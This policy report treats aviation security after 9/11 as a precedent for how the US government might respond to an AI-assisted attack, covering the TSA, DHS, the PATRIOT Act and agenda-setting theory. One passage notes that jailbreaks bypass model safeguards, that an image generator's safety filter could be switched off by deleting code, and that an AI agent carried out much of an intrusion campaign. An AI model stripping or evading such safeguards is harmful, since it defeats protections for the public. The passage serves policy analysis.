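# Aviation security after 9/11 as a precedent for the response to an AI-assisted attack

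## What is the aviation precedent, and what does it predict for AI?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners in the United States. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. Within ten weeks Congress created a federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), to screen everyone who boards a commercial flight. Many checks that are now routine date from the months and years that followed. The number of people flying fell, then recovered and kept growing.

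The aviation precedent is the change in aviation security after 9/11, taken as a guide to what a government would do after a mass-casualty attack carried out with the help of AI. Many people use both aviation and AI for ordinary purposes, and a very few might use them to kill. If the United States reacted to an AI-assisted attack as it reacted to the hijackings, it would check much more strictly who uses AI but let the technology keep growing. It is uncertain whether it would react that way, and the comparison only makes sense in light of the security system that the hijackers got past.

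### Boarding a flight before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, wrote the security rules, and airlines and airports carried them out. Jane Garvey, who ran the agency at the time, later said that airlines screened passengers and bags, while airports secured the grounds and supplied local police.

Airlines mostly hired security firms to staff the checkpoints, and the firms paid badly. Nine days after the attacks, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office gave the Senate the figures in *Aviation Security* (2001). Turnover among screeners at the 19 largest airports averaged 126 percent a year, and one airport reported 416 percent. At another airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant in the same building started its staff at $7. When FAA agents posed as passengers and carried test weapons, screeners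 missed 13 percent of them in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, and the results got worse in the 1990s.

Before 9/11, US airport security relied little on checking identity. The FAA's security chief, Flynn (1996), explained in a letter that airlines had to ask ticket holders for identification, but passengers did not strictly have to show any. An airline could still turn them away under its own policy. Friends and relatives could walk to the gate because the checkpoint required neither a boarding pass nor ID (KPBS, 2021). According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the "no-fly" list had the names of 12 terrorist suspects, while a State Department list had some 60,000.

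*The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, reconstructs how all nineteen hijackers got through the checkpoints. Prescreening flagged all five hijackers on American Airlines Flight 77, three through a computer program that looked for risky passengers and two for inadequate identification. But a flag affected only checked luggage. Three of the five had checked none, and the airline held the other two men's bags until the men were on board. The rules allowed knives with blades under four inches, and the staff's best guess was that the hijackers carried these. Once in the air, they faced flimsy cockpit doors and crews who had learned to cooperate with hijackers, on the theory that hijackers want to negotiate.

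Almost all of these weaknesses were public, since auditors had been reporting them for twenty years. A 1993 proposal to ban knives completely failed because searching for small blades would have clogged the checkpoints. The 9/11 Commission observed that decisive action on aviation security had historically come only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot.

### Securitization

Political scientists describe the change that followed as securitization, the political process by which a government comes to treat an activity mainly as a security threat, which then justifies exceptional measures. The idea comes from Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, who developed it with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out, a person or body with authority declares that something people value, often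 the state, faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, measures that ordinary politics would have blocked become legitimate. If the audience does not accept it, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". Securitization does not depend on how large the danger is. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments treat only terrorism as an emergency. Wæver also warned, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, that those in power can use the label to gain control of an issue.

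The theory's account of the audience is weak. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, points out that the founders never specified how an observer can tell that an audience has accepted the claim, or which audience counts. In 2003, for example, the British government won Parliament's vote for the invasion of Iraq without winning over the public.

A more important gap for this report is that securitization theory predicts exceptional measures but gives almost no indication of which ones. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which applies the theory to AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, reaches much the same conclusion: the theory explains how AI got onto the security agenda, but what governments then do depends on the institutions they already have. Predicting the response to an AI-assisted attack therefore requires a way to sort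 the measures themselves.

### Access control, hardening and capability limits

An access control limits who may use a technology without changing what the technology can do. The FAA imposed one immediately after the attacks when it closed the gates to everyone without a ticket (Yamat, 2026, *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks transformed airport security*). For AI, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggested that developers borrow "know your customer" checks from other industries, verifying who a customer is and then comparing the name with lists of known scammers or potential terrorists.

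Hardening means changing the technology or its target so that misuse fails no matter who attempts it. The standard example is the reinforced cockpit door. Since August 2026, newly built passenger planes in the United States have also needed a second, retractable barrier to protect the flight deck while the cockpit door is open. The AI counterpart is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests from anyone, or to repair the software an attacker would break into. Hardening often depends on a change in behavior too. The 9/11 Commission concluded that before 2001 a stronger door would have made little difference, because a pilot who expected to negotiate would have opened it to save a flight attendant.

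A capability limit is a rule about how powerful a technology may be, or whether anyone may build or offer it at all. The FAA imposed a blunt one for a few days when it grounded all civilian aircraft on September 11. The AI equivalent would be a law that forbids companies to train or release models above some level of ability, and it could last much longer.

Writers on AI do not always make these distinctions. Anderljung and Hazell group rules about who may use a model and rules about which models get built under "modify capabilities". That is reasonable for tracing how misuse causes harm, which is their purpose, but the aviation precedent depends on the difference. Some measures are also hard to classify. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, which made the model worse at one narrow task for every user. That looks like hardening,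 but if a government required the same treatment for, say, most of biology, it would be hard to call it anything but a capability limit.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the main argument for hardening society as well as restricting models. Restrictions become less feasible as training gets cheap enough for small groups, they sometimes fail, and they block good uses along with bad ones. The paper's alternatives include defenses that stop an attack after someone has misused a model and remedies that reduce the damage, though it concedes that these need considerable investment and mostly won't happen on their own.

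### How people reach AI models

What a government can do about AI depends heavily on where the model runs. A modern AI model consists largely of weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on data. Most people use hosted models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor anyone's use, refuse their requests or cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

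Developers try to prevent misuse by training a model to decline certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. None of these safeguards is fully reliable, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass them. The provider of a hosted model can respond by fixing the weakness or closing the account, but nobody can do either for a copy of an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on them as relatively easy to remove. Checking the identity of a provider's customers therefore does nothing about models that people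 have already downloaded.

### Misuse, loss of control and the evidence so far

Misuse is harm that people use an AI system to cause. Loss of control is harm that the system causes against its operators' wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The aviation precedent applies to misuse, because the airliners of September 2001 worked normally under the hijackers' control. It is much less informative about loss of control, where the user may be innocent and an identity check would not detect the problem.

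Companies have mostly said only that they cannot rule out AI helping people develop biological weapons. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that several developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The International AI Safety Report itself, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, left the increase in real-world risk very uncertain, since someone who knows the steps still has to make the weapon. Expert opinion seems to have hardened since then. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, cites an international consensus of scientists that the most advanced models are lowering the expertise needed for biological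 misuse. For cyberattacks, companies have reported actual cases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in 2025 that it had disrupted an intrusion campaign in which its own coding agent did most of the work.

Nobody has publicly tied an attack on the scale of September 2001 to AI assistance. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) comes closest to a formal statement on this, though it covers only open-weight models. It reports no widespread catastrophic misuse so far and sees no reason to take that as evidence of safety. Aviation officials had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar record. In the summer of 2001, no one had hijacked or bombed a domestic flight for more than a decade, and the 9/11 Commission's staff found that many people in the aviation system took this as confirmation that the checkpoints worked.

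An AI-assisted attack could also be harder to attribute. On 9/11, millions of people watched live on television as the second plane hit its tower, and the airlines had the hijackers' names. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and if an engineered disease began to spread, investigators might need years to establish that a person had made it. They might need longer to show that a model had helped, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer. Without evidence of the model's role, there might be no AI-specific response.

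### Five predictions

But if an attack does kill many people in the United States, and the public and Congress accept that AI made it possible, the precedent yields five predictions that events could refute. Because they come from a single case, they cannot show which features of 2001 were essential and which were accidental.

1. **A new agency within about a year.** Congress created the TSA 69 days after the attacks and, as GAO records, moved it into a new Department of Homeland Security under an act of November 2002. If Congress gave the job to an existing office and left it there, the prediction would fail.

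2. **Identity checks as the main tool.** The government would concentrate on who may use powerful models. This is the most debatable reading of the aviation record, because the law that created the TSA also ordered stronger cockpit doors and explosives screening for all checked bags, and neither depends on who the passenger is. For AI the clearest refutation would be a lasting capability limit as the centerpiece of the response.

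3. **Public money and liability protection for the industry.** Both ideas surfaced within weeks in 2001. The House's aviation security bill, described in Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*, authorized $1.5 billion for the direct costs of new security mandates and limited liability for the crashes. AI companies would get something similar. A law that made them easier to sue would point the other way.

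4. **Rules that outlast the fear.** Visitors without a boarding pass still generally cannot go to the gate, and the rule about taking off shoes, mandatory from 2006, survived until July 2025. Earlier history is less tidy. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to certify screening companies, and five years later the agency had still not issued the regulation. In its testimony of September 2001 the GAO warned that resolve had faded after previous tragedies as memories receded. Durable rules may need a very large shock, or an agency whose whole job is to enforce them.

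5. **Continued growth of the activity itself.** Before the attacks, screeners handled more than two million passengers a day, and traffic eventually passed its old level. For AI, growth means both more people using the systems and more capable systems, and a government could permit the first while stopping the second.

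## How were the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security created?

Congress took nearly ten weeks after the attacks to pass an aviation security law. Both parties wanted stronger cockpit doors, more air marshals and tighter checks on luggage. For about half of that time, the main obstacle was a dispute over who should employ the airport screeners.

### The screener dispute

On October 11, 2001, the Senate voted 100–0 for a bill by Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican. The bill would have assigned airport screening to federal employees under the Attorney General. Despite the unanimous vote, the White House had "serious concerns" about federal screeners, and Tom DeLay, the House Republican whip, vowed to fight the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate*. The administration wanted to keep private screeners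 and supervise them more closely.

The House bill, by Don Young of Alaska, would have created the TSA inside the Department of Transportation and let the government choose between federal staff and contractors. On November 1, Democrats offered the Senate's text as a substitute, which would have gone straight to the president if it had passed. *House OKs aviation security bill* (Abrams, 2001) describes President Bush telephoning undecided members all day while Republicans added provisions to win them over, such as uniforms and badges for contract screeners. The substitute failed by 218 votes to 214, so three switched votes would have reversed the result. The House then passed Young's bill 286–139.

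Supporters of federal screeners argued that screening was law enforcement and that contractors had already failed at it. Dick Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, asked, "Do you want to contract out the U.S. Marines?" Supporters also thought that federal officers would do more to persuade nervous passengers to fly again. Opponents expected a bureaucracy that would cost more, perform no better and take years to build, leaving airports exposed in the meantime. They also worried that civil service rules would make bad screeners hard to fire.

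The practical difference between the bills was smaller than the speeches suggested. Young said in the Congressional Record's *Secure Transportation for America Act of 2001* (2001) that the House bill would also have the government set screeners' pay, training and background checks. Young told the House that nothing guaranteed federal employees would do a better job. The country had no federal screening force at the time, so nobody could show that they would.

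Negotiators reached a deal on November 15, and their staff drafted the text overnight. The next day the Senate approved it by voice vote and the House by 410–9, and all nine votes against came from Republicans, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Congress OKs sweeping air security bill*. Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) on November 19 at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington.

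The compromise combined the Senate's federal screeners, who had to be in place within a year, with the House's new agency in the Department of Transportation. The screeners could not strike and could be dismissed at will. Up to five airports, one from each risk category, could test private screening under federal supervision. Two years after the TSA certified that its own workforce was in place, any other airport could apply to switch to contractors. Contractors had to meet the federal hiring standards and match federal pay and benefits, so companies could no longer win contracts by paying screeners badly.

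If Congress ever required identity checks on AI users, the equivalent dispute would be over whether AI companies or a federal agency should carry them out. The aviation dispute suggests that it could delay a law by weeks without casting doubt on whether to have the checks.

### The law's deadlines

The Congressional Research Service noted that years of delay at the FAA had frustrated members of both houses. The law they wrote set many deadlines. The table lists the main requirements. The results come mostly from GAO testimony of September 2003, and *Senate Report 107-293* describes how the TSA met the first deadline.

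| Deadline | Requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 18, 2002 | Some check on every checked bag, by machine, hand search, dogs or bag matching | Met, with machines where airports had them and bag matching |
| February 19, 2002 | TSA takes over aviation security from the FAA | Met |
| November 19, 2002 | Federal screeners at all commercial airports, except the five test sites | Met, with over 40,000 passenger screeners |
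| December 31, 2002 | Explosives detection equipment for every checked bag | About 90 percent of bags |
| As soon as possible | Stronger cockpit doors, locked in flight | Done by April 2003, the FAA's deadline |
| None | Screening of all cargo on passenger planes | Less than 5 percent physically screened by August 2003 |

The law also let the head of the TSA issue urgent security rules at once, without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis. A board drawn mostly from cabinet departments and the intelligence agencies could later overturn those rules.

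The TSA gave first priority to the requirements that had deadlines. For cargo, it relied on a "known shipper" program, which let businesses with an established history send freight by air. The program was a form of access control, in this report's terms, and was much cheaper than inspecting 2.8 million tons of freight a year. GAO and the Transportation Department's inspector general found weaknesses in the program.

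The TSA's history of its founding lists screening all checked bags by the deadline, the end of 2002, among the agency's achievements. That is true only if it includes the tenth of bags that the TSA checked by other means, such as bag matching. Bag matching ensures that a suitcase flies only if its owner does, so it offers no protection against a bomber who is willing to die.

Some airports got up to another year to install the equipment. At other airports, the TSA had put machines in the lobbies to save time and then had to build them into the conveyor systems. The inspector general estimated that this would cost up to $3 billion nationwide. In February 2004, GAO reported that the TSA still could not run every bag through the equipment because it was short of screeners and machines kept breaking down.

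### Hiring 56,000 screeners

During the debate, the FAA estimated that a federal force would need 28,000 full-time staff and cost about $1.8 billion a year. By the end of 2002, the TSA had hired 56,267 screeners. For fiscal year 2004, the administration requested about $1.8 billion for passenger screening and $944 million for baggage screening, together about 50% more than the FAA's estimate. Part of the difference came from checking every bag, which took more than 20,000 people, but the passenger screeners alone still outnumbered the force the FAA had expected.

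The TSA had 13 employees in January 2002. It borrowed executives from companies and other agencies and paid contractors to do most of the recruiting. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005) describes the largest recruiting contract, which went to NCS Pearson. The TSA did not know how many screeners it needed when it invited bids, and told bidders to assume between 28,000 and "50,000 plus". Pearson offered to hire 30,000 through its existing offices for $104 million, expecting to reject only about one applicant in seven.

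Within a month the TSA decided that applicants should be able to reach a test center within two hours' drive, which required about 150 temporary centers. It did not give Pearson a schedule of airports until June. Pearson then had about 13 weeks to find 129,000 qualified people, enough to fill the jobs and keep a reserve, and it assessed about 328,000 applicants to find them. One center was a resort in Telluride, Colorado, where Pearson billed about $1.7 million and 51 screeners were hired. Pearson chose it after its agent had looked at 13 hotels in four towns, most of which were not available for long enough or could not provide a fast data line in time.

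The contract eventually cost $741 million. Government auditors found inadequate records for $298 million of Pearson's claimed expenses. Pearson's president, Mac Curtis, said in Washington Technology's *TSA screener work hits $700M* (2003) that there had been no blueprint and that the deadlines were "immovable". The inspector general largely agreed about the deadlines, finding that they had driven the TSA's decisions more than any analysis of needs or costs. Hiring twice as many people would have raised the bill in any case, and the inspector general could not say how much money better planning would have saved.

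Background checks also fell behind. In the autumn of 2002 the TSA was hiring about 5,000 screeners a week, and more than 500 boxes of paperwork sat unprocessed for months, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004). Some screeners started work before anyone had checked their criminal records. The Associated Press' *Official cites lax security in hiring of screeners* reported that in May 2003 more than 18,000 screeners who had been on the job for at least five months still lacked fingerprint or other required checks, and the agency eventually fired 85 convicted felons. It cleared most of the backlog by October, after a House subcommittee set another deadline.

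The TSA also had too many screeners at some airports and too few at others. It set out to cut 6,000 positions during 2003 as a result, and Congress capped the force at the equivalent of 45,000 full-time staff. Several small airports still had no permanent screeners in early 2004 and depended entirely on a traveling team.

Federal employment fixed the problem auditors had complained about most, screener turnover, which fell to an average of 14 percent a year, about a ninth of the old rate at the largest airports. It is less clear whether the screeners found more weapons. Undercover tests at hundreds of airports between July and November 2003 found widespread failures, according to Government Executive's *Covert tests reveal airport screening failures* (2004). In April 2004 the department's inspector general, Clark Kent Ervin, told a House panel that federal and private screeners had performed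 "equally poorly" (The Washington Times, 2004).

That result gave little support to either side of the 2001 dispute. It suggests that the employer mattered little once the standards were equal. It does not show that the old system had been just as good, because the private screeners at the test airports had to meet the new federal standards and earned at least as much as federal screeners.

The TSA was slow to evaluate how well its screening worked. Government Executive's *TSA falls short in evaluating aviation security programs* (2003) reports the GAO's complaint that the agency tracked its progress in meeting deadlines instead of the effectiveness of its programs. A TSA official replied that airports were safer than before September 11 and that the agency was working on better measures.

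### The Homeland Security Act

The Department of Homeland Security took longer to create, and the White House at first opposed it. In October 2001 Bush appointed Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to coordinate domestic security from an office in the White House, but Ridge had little power over the agencies' budgets or staff. Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, proposed a full department that month, building on an idea from before the attacks. For months the administration replied that coordination was enough.

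Bush changed course on June 6, 2002 and proposed a department larger than Lieberman's. Support for a department had been growing in Congress, and hearings into missed warnings before September 11 were embarrassing the administration. The reversal also let Bush take over an issue that the Democrats had led on. The House passed a bill in July. The Senate then stalled over how freely the president could set aside union and civil service protections for the department's staff, much the same dispute as the earlier one over airport screeners. Republicans won control of the Senate in the November elections, and two weeks later the Senate passed the bill 90–9, largely on the president's terms. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002.

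The act combined 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees, including the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The TSA joined on March 1, 2003, only fifteen months after its creation, while it still had a backlog of background checks. The FBI and the CIA remained outside the department, although their failure to share information before the attacks was one of the main arguments for reform.

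Critics thought that the merger would distract agencies from urgent work. For example, Government Executive's *Air marshals under review following inspector general's investigation* (2004) notes that the federal air marshals changed hands three times in three years, passing from the FAA to the TSA, then with the TSA into the new department, and then to the department's immigration and customs agency. The rationale for the last move was that the agency's roughly 5,000 agents could reinforce the marshals in an emergency, but the department moved the marshals back to the TSA in 2005. That spring, GAO still considered the department's transformation "high-risk", as NBC News' *Rush to secure homeland led to waste, abuse* reported.

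Supporters of the merger argued that nobody had been in charge under the old arrangement. GAO found that nine federal agencies kept 12 separate watchlists, partly on incompatible computers, and recommended that the new department lead their consolidation. The government instead gave that job to a center run by the FBI, outside the department, which suggests that a merger was not the only way to consolidate the lists.

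The TSA's worst hiring failures began in 2002, while it still belonged to the Department of Transportation, so its record does not settle the argument. The new department did oversee the TSA more strictly. By 2005, a DHS board had to approve any purchase above $50 million. In 2002, a single contracting officer had handled the award of the Pearson contract while also handling many of the TSA's other large contracts.

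## Why were these measures adopted and not others?

Most of the measures Congress adopted after September 2001 were existing proposals. Official commissions had recommended passenger profiling, better screeners and a homeland security agency, and the Justice Department had wanted wider surveillance powers since the mid-1990s. Most of these proposals had stalled. Political scientists often use a model from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to explain why stalled proposals suddenly succeed.

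### Kingdon's model

Kingdon built the model from 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. It divides policymaking into three "streams" that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see that a condition needs action, because the statistics get worse or something dramatic happens. In the policy stream, civil servants, congressional staff, academics and lobbyists draft and revise proposals, often for years and out of public view. Proposals last longer if they are technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

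A policy window is a short period in which a stuck proposal can become law. A disaster or an election can open one. Advocates then attach an existing proposal to the new problem and offer it to politicians who need something to support. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, notes that advocates are more likely to succeed when all three streams (problems, policies and politics) come together.

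In this model, a solution often exists before the problem it is used to solve. An agency that has wanted a power for ten years will propose it as the answer to any new crisis. Shelf-ready proposals, which someone drafted and championed before the event, have a large advantage because writing a law from scratch may take longer than the window stays open.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, has studied how disasters open these windows. Kingdon defined a "focusing event" so loosely that the term included a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland narrowed it to a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests worse to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. September 11 met all of these conditions, but an engineered epidemic of disputed origin might not.

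Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, found that the attacks mostly created an opportunity to adopt ideas that terrorism specialists had already been discussing, many of which became law. He also found some real innovation in cockpit security. As Warnement recounts, the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 had already led to long debates about aviation security, so many of the ideas were "on the shelf" in 2001.

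Birkland's book *Lessons of Disaster* distinguishes policy change from policy learning, since a government can pass a law after a disaster without understanding the disaster. To study earthquakes and hurricanes, Birkland checked whether *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002 discussed policy and the underlying science or only obvious features such as wind speed. This is a reasonable way to measure public attention, but it can't show whether officials drew the right lesson.

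### Passenger profiling and baggage screening

President Clinton created the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, chaired by Vice President Al Gore, in July 1996, days after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island and killed 230 people. Many people at first suspected a bomb, though investigators eventually blamed vapor in a fuel tank. That mistaken suspicion created an opportunity for new security measures, and the commission made 31 security recommendations by February 1997.

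The Gore Commission wanted computers to separate the great majority of passengers, who posed little risk, from a small minority who deserved more attention. The FAA and Northwest Airlines were already programming such a system. The commission said that profiles must not use race, religion or the national origin of US citizens, and that neither airlines nor the government should keep permanent databases of the people selected. It also wanted profiling to end once explosives detectors were reliable and fully deployed.

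*FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans* (Pasternak, 2001) reports that airlines did not oppose profiling. Many used it voluntarily, but the FAA was still working on a rule to make it compulsory at the time of the 9/11 attacks. Concerns about discrimination and queues had already weakened the profiling system. When it was computerized in 1997, selected passengers' carry-on bags no longer had to undergo extra screening. Officials mainly feared a bomber who would check a suitcase and not board the flight, although the Gore Commission had warned that some terrorists were "not afraid to die".

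The 2001 law required profiling of all passengers and searches of the carry-on and checked bags of anyone selected. Carol Hallett, president of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, said the failure to use existing profiling techniques might have been directly responsible for the attacks. She was at best partly right, because the existing profiling system had flagged several of the hijackers, but this did not lead to a search that could have stopped them.

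The airlines fought much harder against matching every checked bag to a passenger on board. When Clinton ordered full matching on domestic flights, their association predicted "enormous delays" and a cost of $2.3 billion a year, according to Aviation Week's *Airlines Fear Baggage Match, Fingerprinting Requirements*. That is more than $4 for each of the roughly 500 million passengers a year. Public Citizen's *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public* cites an FAA-funded study that found a cost of 25 to 52 cents per passenger and an average delay of seven minutes on 14 percent of flights. The airlines nevertheless persuaded the commission to settle for spot checks. In 1999 the FAA proposed to let airlines choose among screening every bag by machine, matching every bag, and using profiling to decide whose bags to check.

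Screening every bag by machine also faced a practical objection. The National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) estimated that passengers took about a billion bags a year, including carry-on bags, and judged that the machines then in place could not feasibly screen every checked bag. But airlines barely used the machines they had. Each could examine 225 bags an hour, yet an official from the Transportation Department's inspector general's office told the Senate in 2000 that they were checking fewer than 225 a day.

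After the attacks, although the machines were no better than before, Congress became willing to buy thousands more of them, hire people to run them and accept the delays. This had been called "not feasible" partly because no one was willing to pay what it would cost.

### Screener reform

Proposals for better screeners were even older. In 1990 a presidential commission on the Pan Am bombing called for more rigorous training (Yeoman 2002, *Airline Insecurity*). It also suggested fingerprinting and background checks for airport workers. Pasternak reports that the Air Transport Association hired William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, to testify against the idea in 1992. Webster later said that fingerprint analysis had been too slow and expensive at the time. The FAA settled for checking applicants with gaps in their employment history.

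The Gore Commission revived the proposal in 1996 and also called for the government to certify screening companies. When the FAA drafted the rule, airlines objected to the expense, since they hired the screening companies and would have paid for any improvement. One airline, Casino Express, asked the agency to consider "the economic and administrative burden". Public Citizen calculated that nine large airlines and their association spent $62.9 million on federal lobbying from 1997 through 2000. That total covers every subject they lobbied on, so it indicates how much they could spend to influence policy but not how much they spent on this dispute.

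In June 2000, the GAO found screeners' performance unsatisfactory, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2001, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that airlines and airports often ignored the rules on background checks for employees. These audits gave Congress well-documented failures to cite after the attacks.

They did not settle what should replace the contractors. The Gore Commission considered but rejected taking aviation security away from the FAA. It suggested further study of a national nonprofit corporation, funded by the airlines, to handle screening. Congress had separately asked the FAA to report on transferring security responsibilities, but the agency delayed its report to wait for the commission. The idea of federal screening therefore already existed, but it had no powerful backer until days after the attacks. Kenneth Mead, the Transportation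 Department's inspector general, then recommended that a federal body take over all screening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Did Hijackers Get Past Airport Security?*.

The proposal closest to completion, an FAA rule for certifying screening companies, was not adopted. The White House budget office had approved it by early October 2001, and the FAA had only to publish it. Six weeks later Congress replaced nearly all the screening companies with federal employees. The rule would have been a major reform in August, but after the attacks it looked like a plan to supervise the people the public blamed.

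An executive at the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, told Pasternak that the attacks had not led it to rethink any of its positions on security, but its objections about cost and delay now had much less influence.

### The homeland security department

A national security commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned in 1999 that Americans would probably die on their own soil, possibly in large numbers. In early 2001 it recommended a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. Mac Thornberry, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to create the agency that March.

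The bill made no progress before September 2001. Agencies and the congressional committees that oversaw them stood to lose control, and few voters cared about it. Instead of backing it, Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney in May to review preparations for an attack. The attacks drew wide attention to the proposal, and the administration eventually dropped its opposition.

Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the evidence gave little reason to include FEMA in the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security. Emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon had coped fairly well, while the failures lay in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. The FBI and the CIA were better placed than FEMA to prevent an attack, but FEMA was politically weaker and less able to mobilize allies against the merger. Perrow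 (2006) similarly argues in *The Disaster after 9/11* that the most effective security improvements took place outside the reorganization.

Bush signed the Homeland Security Act two days before he signed the law that established the 9/11 Commission, so the largest reorganization came before the main official inquiry into what had gone wrong. Under Birkland's distinction between policy change and learning, the reorganization was clearly policy change, but it is hard to call it learning.

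### The USA PATRIOT Act

The Justice Department sent Congress a draft of new surveillance powers eight days after the attacks, and Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001. The department could move quickly because it had sought several of the powers before.

One of these measures was the roving wiretap, which lets investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone without getting a new order for each. Criminal investigators could use these taps from 1986, under strict conditions. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress to loosen the conditions. The House refused, because civil libertarians found allies among conservatives who distrusted federal law enforcement after its deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco. Congress loosened them in 1998, with much less publicity, and the PATRIOT Act extended roving taps to foreign intelligence investigations.

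Investigators could easily get an order to record which numbers a telephone dialed. In 2000 the Justice Department also asked for the law to cover the equivalent information for email and web use. The proposal stalled when House members combined it with privacy protections that the department opposed. The PATRIOT Act granted the power without most of those protections.

The department's requests had changed less than Congress's willingness to refuse them. *Follow the Leader* (Merolla and Pulido, 2011) offers an explanation: after an attack, the public rallies behind the president, members of Congress worry about looking divided, and the executive branch has most of the expertise and often a plan. The study examines nine major security proposals since 1945 and finds that presidents, working closely with their agencies, initiated most of them. The creation of the homeland security department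 doesn't fit this pattern well, because Congress led and the president followed. The study also covers only proposals that reference works and historians had singled out as important, so it can't show how often an attack leads to no major law.

Congress set limits even in the PATRIOT Act. The administration's draft would have let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely. Congress instead required the government to charge them or begin deportation within seven days, and it set expiry dates for several of the surveillance powers.

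### Do only shelf-ready ideas pass?

The strengthened cockpit door, which the Gore Commission had not recommended, is the best counterexample. Manufacturers had designed cockpit doors mainly for privacy. Birkland (2001), in *Our political process will keep doing its job*, explained that a stronger door raised a safety problem because a sudden loss of cabin pressure could blow it out and damage the plane's control lines. Yet most airlines had begun reinforcing their doors before the law passed, and the administration set aside $500 million to help. The work was fairly cheap and followed directly from what the hijackers had done.

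In the same article, written less than three weeks after the attacks, Birkland listed guns for pilots among the "more outlandish ideas" that the administration was leaning away from. By November 1 both chambers had voted to let trained pilots carry guns. The idea was not new, but it did not need years of preparation by a commission.

Some proposals that were ready before the attacks still failed after them. The Gore Commission had wanted parcels heavier than a pound to be open to inspection for explosives before they flew on passenger planes. The Postal Service worried that delays would send customers to private delivery companies, and after the attacks a spokeswoman told Pasternak that it still could not slow the mail to X-ray everything. As a stopgap, the government kept mail weighing more than a pound off commercial jets, which was cruder than the proposal but needed no new screening system.

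A proposal for a national identity card failed too. Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle, offered to supply the software for free. Merolla and Pulido cite a survey in which people who worried about terrorism were more likely to support such a card. But the idea had opponents in both parties, and no agency was pushing hard for it. Congress wrote into the Homeland Security Act that it did not authorize a national card. In 2005 Congress took a less direct approach and set federal standards for state driver's licenses.

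Having a draft ready therefore helps a measure pass a great deal, but it is neither necessary nor enough. The stronger claim, that only old ideas pass, is also hard to test, because people had written so much about aviation security by 2001 that a historian could find a precedent for nearly anything Congress did. A fair test would list the proposals available on September 10, including those since forgotten, and count how many passed.

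### What to look for in a crisis

The model is more useful for deciding what to investigate, such as who has already drafted a measure and whether the draft is a general recommendation or text that a legislature could vote on. For AI, such text already exists in several bills before Congress that would regulate the most advanced models.

Adoption also depends on which agency wants the measure. The Justice Department got most of the surveillance powers it wanted within seven weeks. The Postal Service did not want to inspect parcels, and a presidential commission's support for inspection was not enough to overcome its opposition. An agency may also be too weak to refuse a measure, as FEMA was.

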